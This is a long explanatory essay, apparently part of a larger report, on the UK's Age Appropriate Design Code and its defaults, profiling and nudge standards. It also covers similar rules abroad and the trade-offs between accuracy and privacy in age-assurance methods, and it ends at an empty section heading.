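# Age-appropriate design codes as a model for regulating default AI behavior

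## What is an age-appropriate design code?

An age-appropriate design code is a set of rules on how companies build and configure online services that children are likely to use. The rules cover, for example, whether a new account starts out private, whether an app tracks a child's location, and whether it uses a child's viewing history to pick the next video. They mostly leave the content of the video to other laws. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the first such code, the Age Appropriate Design Code, also known as the Children's Code ("the Code"). It came into force in September 2020. Ireland, Brazil, Australia and several American states have since adopted or begun work on similar rules.

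### Where the Code came from

On 11 December 2017, the House of Lords debated the Data Protection Bill, which would supplement the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in British law. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who founded the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, introduced amendments requiring the Information Commissioner to write standards for the design of services that children use. She argued that self-regulation had failed (Hansard, *Monday 11th December 2017*, 2017). She wanted the Commissioner to consider whether children's settings should be private by default and whether a service could justify holding a child's location, school or photographs. "Perhaps most importantly", she added, the Commissioner would have to look at design features whose only purpose is to keep a user online.

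The government backed her, and its minister, Lord Ashton, read out a list of minimum topics for the code, including default privacy settings, location tracking, profiling and the strategies companies use to keep users engaged for longer. The amendments became section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*.

The ICO then spent eighteen months on the text. The *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), from DCMS, the ministry then in charge of digital policy, counts 97 responses to a call for views in 2018 and 446 to a public consultation in April and May 2019. Most respondents liked the code's aims, but online services and their trade associations worried about whether it was proportionate and whether the ICO was going beyond data protection.

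The ICO's consultation draft, *Age appropriate design* (2019), was stricter than the final code. It required services to give every user the child protections unless they had "robust age-verification mechanisms", whereas the final version accepts whatever certainty about age suits the risk. The draft also barred companies from using nudges to make children extend their use. The final standard on nudges omits this, although Kidron had singled out that feature of online design, and covers only personal data and privacy settings. The final text still lists engagement strategies, such as timed notifications that respond to inactivity, among the things that may harm children, but a complaint about them has to rely on the broader standards on profiling and harmful uses of data.

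The government laid the Code before Parliament on 11 June 2020. Either House could have blocked it within 40 days, but neither did. The ICO issued the Code on 12 August, and it came into force on 2 September 2020. Companies had until 2 September 2021 to conform, the longest transition period the Act allowed.

### How the Code binds anyone

The Code is guidance with a special legal status, and failing to meet one of its standards can lead to a fine only indirectly. Suppose a video app turns on profiling for every 14-year-old who signs up, when under the Code it should be off. The ICO cannot fine the company just for departing from the Code, because under section 127 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, failing to follow it "does not of itself" expose anyone to legal proceedings.

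The ICO must instead decide whether the company broke data protection law. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to process personal data fairly, and Article 25 requires them to process, by default, only the data that each purpose needs. These terms are broad, and a company could argue for a long time about what is "fair" to a 14-year-old. The Code helps settle such questions because Section 127 requires the ICO and the courts to take any relevant provision of it into account.

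The company may still argue that it protected children in some other way. Ashton told the Lords that a company could do this, but that it would have to demonstrate compliance and that ignoring a statutory code would "weigh heavily" against it. If the argument fails, the ICO can fine the company for the unfair processing, up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

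This arrangement lets the ICO write in plain terms about buttons and settings without Parliament having to legislate for each one. But the ICO can bring a case only for a breach of the underlying law, so it cannot act against a design feature that involves no personal data, however bad it may be for children.

Parliament has since strengthened the foundations. Section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* amends Article 25 to add what it terms "children's higher protection matters". Since 5 February 2026, according to the law firm CMS, online services that children are likely to use have had a legal duty to consider three things:

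- how best to protect and support children who use the service;
- that children are less aware of the risks of data use and of their rights;
- that children's needs differ with age and stage of development.

Kidron's charity, 5Rights Foundation, credits the amendment jointly to her and the government in *UK bolsters legal basis of Age Appropriate Design Code*. The amendment does not turn the 15 standards into law. *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, by the law firm Kennedys, describes it as embedding the Code's core principles in primary legislation while leaving the Code itself non-binding. According to a briefing on the legal news site Mondaq, the ICO thinks a company already following the Code probably meets the new duty. The ICO updated its wider guidance on children's data in May 2026 but left revision of the Code for later. *Five years of the Children's Code*, which 5Rights published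 in September 2026, blames weak enforcement for the Code's shortcomings and asks the government to put the whole Code into primary legislation.

### Who must follow it, and the 15 standards

The Code defines a child as anyone under 18. This age limit was not obvious at the start, because the government had first announced protections for under-16s and other parts of the bill used lower ages.

The Code covers an online service if it uses personal data and is "likely to be accessed by children" in the UK. The second condition is the more important. *Age appropriate design* (ICO, 2022) explains that Parliament chose it because child-protection rules in other countries had covered only services designed for children and so missed many that children actually used. The ICO reads "likely" as more probable than not. The Code can therefore cover a social network, search engine, game, streaming service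 or news site that is not aimed at children, even if it is funded by advertising. It also covers connected toys. It does not cover scheduled broadcasting, websites that only describe an offline business, or online counselling services. A service that children should not use, such as a pornography site, is supposed to keep them out and need not be child-friendly.

A covered service has to meet all of the following standards, so far as they are relevant to it.

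| | Standard | What the service should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best interests of the child | Treat them as a primary consideration in design |
| 2 | Data protection impact assessments | Analyse in writing the risks its data use poses to children, and reduce them |
| 3 | Age-appropriate application | Establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risk, or apply the standards to everyone |
| 4 | Transparency | Explain data use briefly, prominently and in language a child of that age can follow |
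| 5 | Detrimental use of data | Avoid uses shown to harm children's wellbeing, or that go against industry codes, other regulations or official advice |
| 6 | Policies and community standards | Uphold its own published rules |
| 7 | Default settings | Start at "high privacy" unless it has a compelling reason not to |
| 8 | Data minimisation | Collect and keep only what the features a child is knowingly using need |
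| 9 | Data sharing | Keep children's data to itself unless it has a compelling reason to disclose it |
| 10 | Geolocation | Leave tracking off by default, and show when it is on |
| 11 | Parental controls | Tell the child about them, and show when a parent is monitoring |
| 12 | Profiling | Leave it off by default, and guard against harm when it is on |
| 13 | Nudge techniques | Never steer children towards giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy |
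| 14 | Connected toys and devices | Include tools that make conformity with the Code possible |
| 15 | Online tools | Give children easy ways to use their data rights and report concerns |

A compelling reason under standards 7, 9, 10 or 12 must take account of the child's best interests. Selling the child's data is unlikely to count as one.

### Regulating design and regulating content

Three terms in that table matter most. A *default* is the state a service is in until someone changes it. *Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to predict or infer things about a person, for example to choose adverts or videos. A *nudge technique* is a design feature that leads users towards the option the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button beside a "no" in small print.

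Rules on these three things work differently from rules on content. Suppose a film service has a 15-year-old customer. Under the on-demand programme rules of Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the service may offer certain restricted material only if under-18s will not normally see or hear it. Someone has to look at the film to apply that rule. Under the Code's profiling standard, the same service must normally keep off any optional feature that recommends films from the child's viewing history. Someone can check that the feature is off without knowing what any of the films are about.

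(Content rules have grown alongside the Code. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, for instance, Ofcom now polices age checks on pornography sites, through Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025).)

The ICO relied on this distinction when it assured news publishers that it "is not a content regulator", in answers that DCMS attached to its memorandum. That is right about the default rule. But if the 15-year-old turns recommendations on, the service must have measures in place to keep harmful material out of them, so somebody has to look at what the films contain. The ICO's examples of harmful material include pornography and posts that promote suicide, self-harm or anorexia.

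The ICO's answer is that the duty arises from what the company does with the child's data. Data protection law makes a company responsible for what it uses a child's data to show that child, though not for what other people post. The company's responsibility is greater than if the child had gone looking for the same post. This distinction is coherent, but it means that a rule about profiling can end up depending on judgments about content. That matters little in the UK, but it has mattered a great deal in court in the United States, where the constitution protects speech more strongly.

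### The spread abroad

The ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* names Ireland and California as places that emulated the Code. 5Rights Foundation adds Maryland, Brazil and, most recently, Australia. Both organisations have an interest in the Code looking influential, but the borrowing is fairly easy to check because some version of the phrase "likely to be accessed by children" recurs across these texts.

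Ireland was the first to follow the Code. In December 2021, its Data Protection Commission published *Fundamentals for a Child-Oriented Approach to Data Processing*, which also uses the "likely to be accessed" test and treats anyone under 18 as a child. Like the Code, it is guidance on the GDPR, and it is influential because many large American platforms run their European business from Dublin.

California passed its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in September 2022, followed by Maryland in 2024 and Vermont and Nebraska in 2025. California and Maryland adopted the British code's impact assessments and high-privacy defaults, but put them in statute rather than guidance. A trade association of technology companies sued over both laws. EPIC, a privacy group, and the youth coalition Design It For Us have continued campaigning and have released a model design code for 2027.

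Brazil's law on children's digital rights, signed in September 2025 and in force since March 2026, covers products that minors are likely to access and requires the most protective settings by default. It goes well beyond the Code by adding duties about content.

Australia has stayed closer to the British method. A December 2024 law required the privacy regulator to write a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026, covering services children are likely to access. But in Australia, breaching a registered privacy code is itself a breach of the Privacy Act, so the regulator can skip the extra step the ICO has to take.

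The European Commission issued similar guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, but based them on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than on data protection law. They recommend that platforms make minors' accounts private by default and turn off features such as autoplay and push notifications by default. The guidelines therefore address prolonged use, which the ICO had dropped from its standard on nudges. They are not directly binding, but the Commission uses them as a benchmark when judging whether a platform has met its duty to protect minors. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act (European Commission, 2026).

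Firmer rules may follow. *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that planned legislation could cover addictive design, recommender systems and account settings. An EU Kids Act was announced later that September, and Ireland's Ombudsman for Children’s Office welcomed the announcement, arguing that platforms should be safe for children by design.

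## What do the rules on defaults, profiling and nudges require?

Suppose a 14-year-old in the UK opens a new video app that is free and funded by advertising. She can search for videos, follow other people, upload her own clips and scroll through a feed of recommendations. The company has already solved the separate problem of working out that she is under 18.

Six of the Code's 15 standards determine which settings a child starts with and how the company may ask her to change them. They cover default settings, data minimisation, data sharing, geolocation, profiling and nudge techniques. Two more, on the child's best interests and on detrimental uses of data, are the tests for hard cases. When the regulator revises the standards, it will have to lay the new version before Parliament, according to Mondaq. The regulator is now the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions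 on 30 September 2026 with the same powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### The core service and everything else

The company first has to divide its uses of her data into core and optional ones. A use is core if the company could not deliver the service she signed up for without it. For example, when she searches for skateboarding videos, the app has to process the words she types, so she gets no setting to turn that off. Optional uses normally need a setting, which has to be on its most private option by default.

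Companies have an incentive to label as much of their profiling as possible "core". The ICO warns that it "will look very carefully" at such claims, and it excludes marketing, service improvement and indirect funding from the definition. So profiling for adverts is not core just because adverts pay for the video app. The ICO allows for rare exceptions, such as a voucher service, whose users come for the offers.

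The feed is a harder case, because the company could argue that a feed fitted to the viewer is the product. The profiling standard tests whether any usable service would remain without the profiling, and the ICO reads "core" narrowly, as "completely intrinsic to the service". This app would still have search, the accounts she follows and perhaps a list of popular videos, so its personalised recommendations look optional. A company whose app had only the feed would have a better argument, even though its app would give children fewer ways to find a video.

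The data minimisation standard stops the company from getting round this by bundling. The company may collect only the data it needs for the parts of the service that the child is "actively and knowingly" using, and must let her choose those parts separately. In the ICO's example of a music service, searching for tracks, getting recommendations based on past listening and sharing what you are playing are separate elements. The video company therefore cannot put recommendations, adverts and location behind one switch marked "personalise my experience". The standard also limits how long collection lasts. A map app may track a child to her destination, but must stop when she arrives or closes the map.

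### What the 14-year-old finds on arrival

The standard on default settings defines "high privacy" fairly exactly. Until the child changes a setting, other users cannot see her personal data, the company uses it only for what is essential to the service, and other companies cannot use it for their own purposes. For the video app, the ICO's standards produce roughly the following results.

| Use of her data | On arrival | What the company may ask | If she says yes |
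|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms, to find videos | On, with no setting | Nothing | Does not arise |
| Showing her profile and clips to other users | Off | Whether to make them visible | She can keep the change or return to private at the end of the session |
| Recommendations from her viewing history | Off | Whether to use the history for this purpose | The company must keep harmful material out of them |
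| Adverts based on her behaviour | Off | Whether she consents, as a separate question | The company must follow the advertising rules that protect children |
| Location, to suggest local videos | Off | Whether to use it, no more precisely than the feature needs | A clear sign shows when tracking is active |
| Location, visible to other users | Off | Whether to show it | It goes off again after the session |
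| Passing data to other companies | Off | Whether to share it with a named recipient for a stated purpose | The company still needs a compelling reason, and must check how the recipient handles data |
| Reminders to come back after a few days away | Off | Whether she wants them | The company must still consider whether they harm her |

The last row comes from the ICO's *FAQs on the 15 standards of the Children's code*. The Code doesn't cover a notice that goes to every user without using personal data. A reminder triggered by a user's own inactivity does use personal data, and because the app works without such reminders, they must be off by default.

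When the company releases a new version, it should also keep the choices she has made, and any new setting should start at high privacy. If she watches on a family tablet, the ICO wants her to have her own profile wherever possible, so that she does not get the less private settings a parent has accepted.

### The compelling reason, and who has to prove it

A company may depart from the standards on defaults, sharing, geolocation or profiling only if it can "demonstrate a compelling reason" that takes account of the child's best interests. The word "demonstrate" puts the burden on the company, as does the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a company to be able to show that it complies. The duty that Parliament added in 2025 also puts the burden on the company. The ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children’s personal information?* says services must be able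 to demonstrate that they took children's needs into account.

The company should be ready to demonstrate its case by showing the ICO its impact assessment, its policies and its records of how it uses data. Even if the case fails, good documentation makes the ICO more likely to give the company time to fix the problem.

The ICO does not define "compelling". It gives examples in the Code and the FAQs, from which a company has to work out the rest:

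- An app may detect that a disabled child needs subtitles or signing, and keep providing them by default.
- A news service may be able to personalise its feed by default, because children have a right to information, but probably only if it has editorial control over the content and follows a press or broadcasting code.
- A service may have a case for using location data to measure regional demand, if the measurement is unintrusive enough. It may not pass that data on or use it to target local adverts.
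- A service may share data to protect a child from abuse.

In each of these cases, the child gains something or loses very little. So the video app could probably keep subtitles on for a child who relies on them. It could not easily justify turning on recommendations by default, because no editor selects the videos people upload and the main argument for the default would be that children watch more.

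The ICO's guidance is slightly inconsistent here. In its FAQs, the ICO also counts delivering the core service as a compelling reason for a setting to start on, and gives the example of a banking app that relies on spending data. Under the Code itself, core uses need no privacy setting, so the exception should never come up. The difference matters because a child can still turn off a setting that starts on for a compelling reason.

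"Best interests" comes from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes them "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The ICO reads this as allowing companies to pursue their own interests, though it thinks a commercial interest is unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. According to the Code's impact assessment, the ICO's *Age Appropriate Design Code* (2020), Kidron had told the Lords that the standards should put the child's best interests above any other consideration. "A primary consideration" is a weaker standard because it allows other considerations to be primary too.

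The ICO also considered listing what would be in children's best interests, but decided that a list would be impracticable and inflexible across so many kinds of service. That is probably right, but it leaves each company to be the first to apply a test meant to restrain it.

### How the company may ask

The company may ask the 14-year-old whether she wants recommendations, but the standard on nudge techniques governs how it asks. The company must not lead or encourage her to hand over unnecessary data or weaken her privacy. Of the six standards, only those on nudge techniques and data minimisation have no exception for compelling reasons.

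The ICO illustrates three ways of doing that. A company can make one answer more prominent, as with the large green "yes" described earlier. It can word one answer to sound much better than the other. Or it can make the more private option harder to choose, by requiring six clicks instead of one or by adding a delay. The company also must not push her to lie about her age, for example by filling in an older age range.

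So the app may ask "Use the videos you watch to suggest others?" and show "yes" and "no" in the same size and colour. It may not label the answers "Yes, show me the best videos" and "No, I'll miss out".

None of the three examples deals with repetition. A company could ask a child the same neutral question every evening until she gave in. A complaint would have to rest on the general ban on leading children towards less privacy, and the company would reply that it had only asked a neutral question.

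The screen also has to explain, in writing, video or audio, what will happen to her data and the risks involved. For 13- to 15-year-olds, the ICO recommends a prompt to ask a parent or another trusted adult for help, and to leave the setting alone if they are worried or do not understand. An app should tell a seven-year-old to leave the setting as it is or get help, while a 17-year-old can check with any trusted source of information. If the risks are high, the company should consider further measures, such as another age check.

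All this is also a nudge in the other direction, which the ICO openly permits. Apps may steer younger children towards privacy and taking breaks. For teenagers, the ICO prefers more neutral designs that make them think before they choose.

But the 14-year-old makes the final decision. The ICO considered requiring companies to put changes to children's default settings behind a parental control, and rejected the idea because it could hold back the development of children's autonomy. Many parents might have liked it. In the ICO's research, 83% wanted their child's location sharing with other apps, websites and games to be off by default, and half did not want the child to be able to change it. Under UK data protection law, children can consent to an online service's use of their data from age 13. A 12-year-old would need a parent's consent for any setting that relies on consent.

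### What follows when she says yes

If a child lets other users see her location, the ICO's code requires the setting to switch back off when the session ends, unless the company has a compelling reason to keep it on. For other settings, she should normally be able to choose between a permanent change and one that lasts for the session. The ICO treats location differently because someone who can follow a child's movements can find her, and it lists abduction and sexual abuse among the risks. The reset protects a child who forgets that she turned location sharing on.

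Recommendations are a bigger problem, because the company has to keep harmful material out of them once a child turns them on. Suppose she watches a few videos about healthy eating. The system infers an interest in dieting and, because more extreme videos hold her attention longer, is showing her clips that promote anorexia within a week. The ICO describes this gradual drift from a child's original interest towards less suitable material as one of the more worrying kinds of profiling.

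To guard against this, the ICO suggests tagging content, giving users robust ways to report it, employing some human moderators, and testing the algorithm as part of the impact assessment. The company can judge what harms children from film classification, age ratings on games, advertising rules and official medical advice, and the ICO does not expect it to develop its own theory. If any of these sources treats a type of material as harmful to children, the company should assume it is also harmful in a recommendation feed. Where the evidence is inconclusive, the ICO wants companies to err on the side of caution.

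If the company cannot put suitable measures in place, it may not profile children to recommend content, and it must make sure that they cannot switch this profiling on. A child's agreement is therefore necessary for profiling but may not be enough.

In its FAQs, the ICO assures social media platforms, much as it assured news publishers, that it will not police what they recommend. But it can't decide whether a company's measures are adequate without some view on which videos are bad for a 14-year-old.

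The standard on detrimental use applies whether or not a child has changed any settings. It bars uses of data that are obviously harmful to children or that official advice warns against. In practice, it mainly affects features that keep children watching. The UK's Chief Medical Officers had asked technology companies to take a precautionary approach and remove addictive capabilities. On that basis, the ICO tells companies to avoid autoplay that uses personal data to prolong viewing, to present the choice to continue neutrally, and to provide ways of taking a break, such as a pause button. It says that data-driven features that make it hard for children to stop are likely to breach the GDPR's fairness requirement.

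The evidence for this rule was weaker than for the rules on location. The ICO acknowledged that researchers disputed the harm from such features, and it considered not endorsing the medical advice. It decided precaution was justified because the advice came from the people responsible for children's health. The rule also applies only where personal data is used, so the Code does not cover an app that plays the next clip in the same fixed order for everyone, even if it keeps a child up just as late.

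### What the ICO expected the rules to cost and achieve

The ICO quantified only one cost, that of reading the Code. It assumed that a manager at each company would read all 34,402 words at 75 words a minute. That would take 7.64 hours and, at £26.91 an hour, cost £206 per company, or £60 million across about 290,000 businesses. As a stand-in for the number of businesses affected, the ICO used a government estimate for the planned law on online harms, which would cover a different set of services.

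Companies told the ICO that services funded by behavioural advertising might no longer be viable if they had to leave it off by default. The ICO agreed that the highest costs would probably come from this requirement, though it had seen no evidence from which to estimate them. It did not count these costs against the Code because it reasoned that existing law already required consent for this kind of advertising, and a default setting cannot count as consent.

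That seems legally correct. It also means that Parliament learned very little from the assessment about how having to follow the law would affect the finances of an ad-funded video app that had been ignoring it. The ICO did attribute the costs of redesigning other defaults, location settings and nudges to the Code, but could not quantify any of them.

The ICO expected 14.2 million children to benefit from higher privacy standards and less online risk, and up to 15.6 million parents to worry less. It divided the £60 million among all of them, which came to about £2 each. It did not estimate how much harm the rules would prevent. Its method called for excluding the benefits of existing law, as well as the costs, but the 14.2 million figure counts every dependent child in the country. The ICO concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. That may well be true, but it is a judgment, because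 the assessment doesn't total either one. The ICO promised to revisit the assessment a year after companies had to conform.

### What an inspector can check

Anyone with a phone can check much of these standards. An inspector can open an account as a 14-year-old and see whether the profile starts private, whether the switches for recommendations, adverts and location are off, and whether each purpose has its own switch. She can turn on visible location, close the app, and see whether the setting is off when she reopens it. She can also easily spot the cruder nudges by comparing the buttons and counting the clicks each answer takes.

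The inspector needs records, and perhaps technical tests, to check minimisation and sharing, because these happen mostly on the company's servers and in its contracts. A switch that is off on the screen does not prove that the company has stopped using the data. Whether the company minimises or shares data is still a question of fact, and the company usually knows the answer.

Even if the company handed over everything it had, two careful inspectors could still disagree about whether the feed is intrinsic to the service, whether a reason is compelling, whether the safeguards on recommendations are good enough, and whether a feature harms children or merely appeals to them. American companies have gone to court over similar wording. The borrowed rules help with some of these questions. For example, an age rating can settle whether a film is suitable for a 14-year-old, but most clips that people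 upload have no rating.

Most of these disputes arise when a company wants a setting to be on by default, or after a child has agreed to change one. The ICO expects that many children will never change their settings. For these children, the default usually matters most, and an inspector can check it in a few minutes.

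## How does a service decide who gets the child defaults?

The company in the last section knew that its new user was 14. A real company often knows only the date of birth a user typed at sign-up, and a 14-year-old can easily type an earlier one. If she does, she gets the adult settings, however carefully the company designed the ones for children.

Under Standard 3 of the Code, a company can either establish users' ages with a certainty that suits the risks of its data use and give the child protections only to children, or give them to everyone. The ICO's *Age appropriate application* tells the company to first assess the risks its data use poses to children, and then consider how sure it is of each user's age. If it is not sure enough, it has to reduce the risk, check ages better, or apply the standards to all users, including those who say they are adults.

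In its FAQs, the ICO declines to specify how certain a company must be of a user's age at each level of risk, because it says every service is different. According to the ICO, a company only needs to know whether a user is under 18 to set the defaults on privacy, profiling, sharing and location, but it needs an age range to write an explanation that a seven-year-old can follow.

### Four ways to find out

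With self-declaration, a user only has to enter a date of birth. The ICO accepts it for low-risk data use, or alongside other methods. A company can slightly discourage lying by not steering users towards an adult age, and by not letting them enter a new age straight after the first. But if an 11-year-old claims to be 13 so that she can join, the company will think she has turned 18 when she is 16 and remove the child settings two years early.

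Behavioral inference, also called age inference, is a form of profiling in which a model estimates a user's age from what she watches and searches for, where she is and who her friends are. She does not have to do anything, but the estimate takes time. Four of the six companies the ICO questioned used this method. According to the ICO's *What we’ve learned about profiling for age assurance*, the fastest model for tailoring a service took 4.2 days to assign an age, and some had no time limit. When the result was inconclusive, most of the platforms used the age the user had declared, and only one treated her as under 18.

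Facial age estimation needs an image of the user's face but no name or document. It was the most commonly offered method among the 32 services covered by Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), so the ICO's FAQs are out of date in describing it as largely in research and development. Ofcom wants companies to add two safeguards. "Liveness detection" makes it harder for a child to hold up a photograph of an adult. A "challenge age" sends anyone who looks younger than a set age to a second check. Four of the five social media services in the study that used face estimates to restrict access to adult material had no challenge age.

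Identity checks rely on an official or financial record. The user might photograph a passport and take a selfie to match it, or let her bank confirm her age. These checks can give the most certainty, but they need the most sensitive data and exclude people who lack the right records. A specialist company can run the check and send the service only a "yes" or "no", so the service never sees the passport.

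In families, an adult already registered with the service can instead set up a child's profile and confirm the child's age. This requires little extra data, but it depends on the adult telling the truth.

### What the errors add up to

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, 10% of whom are under 18. Its model correctly flags 90% of the children as under 18, but also wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These figures are illustrative, as the companies that answered the ICO gave it no error rates.

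The model finds 90,000 children and misses 10,000. It also flags 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, or 5%. So the service puts 135,000 users on child settings, and a third of them are adults. In the ICO's terms, the model's *recall*, the share of all children it finds, is 90%, and its *precision*, the share of flagged users who are children, is 67%.

The same model does much better or worse on precision depending on who uses the service:

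| Share of users under 18 | Children missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 25,000 | 5% |

A company that advertises a "90% accurate" age-estimation model tells the public very little unless it also publishes how often the model classifies children as adults, how often it classifies adults as children, and what share of the company's users are children.

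The company can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. For example, it might set the model to flag anyone who could plausibly be under 18. If this caught 98% of the children in the original example but also flagged 15% of the adults, 2,000 children would remain on adult settings and 135,000 adults would be put on child settings. A second check, such as a face scan, could then return most of those adults to adult settings. The 2,000 children would stay on adult settings because they wouldn't be asked to take the second check.

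Under the Code, mistaking some adults for children seems better than failing to identify some children. An adult whom the model flags by mistake starts with a private profile and no personalised recommendations, and can change both in a minute or two. A child whom the model misses may start with a public profile and behavioural adverts. But the company earns less from every adult who stays on child settings, so it has a commercial incentive to flag fewer people.

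The settings given to users the model cannot classify also matter. Suppose the original model cannot classify 20,000 of the 100,000 children, and half of those had claimed to be adults. If the company relies on declared age, those 10,000 get adult settings. The model also wrongly classifies 8,000 of the other 80,000 children as adults, bringing the total on adult settings to 18,000. Giving child settings to every unclassified user would reduce that total to 8,000 without any improvement in the model.

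Guidance from both the ICO and Ofcom points toward giving users the child defaults until the company has assessed their age. Under the ICO's FAQs, a company that has not yet estimated a user's age may use optional profiling only to estimate it, or where the company can show that the profiling is in the child's best interests. Ofcom, which enforces separate duties on harmful content, expects companies to protect everyone they have not determined to be an adult, whatever age the user has declared. Most of the platforms that answered the ICO were not taking this approach.

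### What the regulators found in 2026

Age checks spread quickly once the Online Safety Act's child protection duties took effect in July 2025. The 32 services in Ofcom's study completed more than 69 million checks in the second half of that year, 23 times as many as in the first half. Cost does not seem to be much of an obstacle for them, since the median price was about six pence a check, though Ofcom found signs that smaller services might struggle.

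Four of the nine social media services in the study relied first on inferring users' ages from their behavior. To test this method, Ofcom asked each company how many users it applied child protections to, and compared the answer with its own estimate of how many children used the service. Some companies' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Ofcom concluded that these companies may have failed to detect a significant proportion of their child users.

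This evidence is suggestive. The main problem, which Ofcom acknowledges, is that its own estimates include people who use a service without logging in, while the companies mostly counted accounts. That could explain part of the gap. But the companies' totals are also inflated by adults flagged as children by mistake, so the companies may be missing more children than the gap suggests. The company in the illustration would report 135,000 protected users, more than the 100,000 children it has, and still miss 10,000 of those children.

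Ofcom told companies to replace or supplement age inference unless they could prove that it worked. It also announced in *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) that it had opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks.

The ICO was pressing the same companies about younger children. In March 2026 it published an open letter telling platforms with a minimum age to stop relying on self-declaration, and wrote directly to TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (ICO, 2026) also mentions the regulator's recent fines against Reddit and MediaLab, the owner of Imgur, for failures that included missing age checks. According to Biometric Update's *UK ICO wants platforms to go further on age assurance*, the letter named facial age estimation, digital ID and one-time photo matching as workable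 alternatives to self-declaration.

The replies did not satisfy the ICO (2026), which said on 21 May that some platforms were taking or considering extra steps but none had yet introduced "new, viable and privacy friendly" checks. MLex's *Platforms' privacy upgrades have reached millions of children, UK watchdog says* (2026) reports that by August Snapchat had committed to the ICO to tighten its age checks, and the regulator was still considering action against six high-risk services. The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says CyberSafeKids* (2026) reports that in Ireland that September, opening an account on YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat or Instagram still required only a declared age.

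Determined children would still try to get round better checks. In August the ICO published a survey of more than 4,000 children aged eight to 17 and their parents. Turner reports in *Children Easily Bypassing Parental Controls, ICO Finds* that 52% of the children said they would find a way round an age check if they wanted to use a service. The figure was 64% among children whose parents had already helped them get past an age limit. Of the parents, 31% said they had helped in this way, which makes a parent's word about a child's age less reliable.

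The 52% figure measures what children say they would do. Ofcom found that only a relatively small minority reported having got round strong checks or used a virtual private network (VPN) to avoid restrictions, though it warned that some may not have admitted it. Both findings can be true, because a child who can enter a false birthday doesn't need to get round a face scan.

A child's motive to lie about her age also matters. The Code lets a 14-year-old turn on most of the optional features herself, so she gains fairly little by posing as an adult. An 11-year-old has to lie to get into a service with a minimum age of 13. Many 14-year-olds will have to lie to get in too if the UK goes ahead with its ban on certain social media for under-16s, which the government announced in June 2026 and expects to bring into force in spring 2027.

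Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) in October to prepare for the ban. It identified four suitable methods (facial age estimation, banking checks, digital ID and photo ID), according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks*. Its list for checks at 18 has seven. Passing the new check will show only that a user is 16 or over. The Code protects children until they are 18, so the platform will still have to find out which of the users who pass are 16 or 17, or give all of them the child defaults.

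### The privacy objection

To find the children among its users, a company has to check the adults as well. According to *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), many adults will have to prove their age under the planned ban. A policy of collecting less data about 14-year-olds could therefore leave companies holding scans of 50-year-olds' passports. Inferring age from behavior is more awkward because it uses viewing histories and searches, the same data that a company may not use for a child's recommendations until she agrees. The inference may also use data about her friends.

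Some people will not be able to pass an age check that requires identity documents. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) reports that about 150,000 16- and 17-year-olds in the UK have neither a passport nor a driving licence. The ICO advises companies not to make identity documents the only option unless the risks really warrant it, partly because children with little parental support would lose access to services suitable for them.

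The ICO acknowledges a tension between age checks and data protection law but says careful design can resolve it. A company may collect only the minimum data it needs to establish age. It may use the result to set a child's defaults or keep harmful material away from her, but not to send her birthday offers. It should not use a check that creates greater data risks than the risks the check is meant to address.

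Deleting data after use protects privacy better in one-off checks than in inference, because a company can delete a face image once it has a result, while an inference model has to keep analysing what people do. The platforms that use inference told Ofcom that privacy was one of their reasons for choosing it. Inference does spare users from showing a face or a document, but they give up more data over time and may not notice. With either method, users have to trust the company to delete what it promised to delete.

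### Protecting everyone instead

Under the Code's second route, every account starts out private, with profiling and location off, so the company does not need to know anyone's age to get the defaults right. The ICO says adults need not be "infantilised", since they can change their settings. The company can still use what users tell it about their age. For example, it can show a self-declared ten-year-old an explanation written for that age and offer her the other versions too.

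But age matters again when a user changes a setting. As described in the last section, a company that recommends videos based on a child's viewing history must keep harmful material out of those recommendations. So once a user turns recommendations on, the company has to find out whether she is a child or make the feed safe enough for one.

Under the 2027 model bill from EPIC and Design It For Us, every account would start with addictive feeds and other harmful features and data uses switched off, whatever the user's age. A company would check a user's age only if it offered such a feature and the user specifically asked for it. EPIC says this would let companies and consumers avoid age checks entirely in many cases. It released the first version of the bill early in 2026 and says New Jersey and Illinois have since enacted parts of it. It also expects the approach to hold up better in American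 courts, where California's age-estimation rule has reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Ofcom's study offers some support for the idea. Five of the social media services it examined asked for proof of age only when a user tried to open adult material or features, and only a low proportion of their users completed a check. A recommendation feed is different because it is the main reason people use many apps. If 200,000 of the million users in the earlier example asked for the feed, the other 800,000 would never face a check. If 900,000 asked for it, only 100,000 would avoid a check under the bill, and the company would again have to sort children from adults with the same imperfect methods.

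## How strongly do defaults steer people, and when do they fail?

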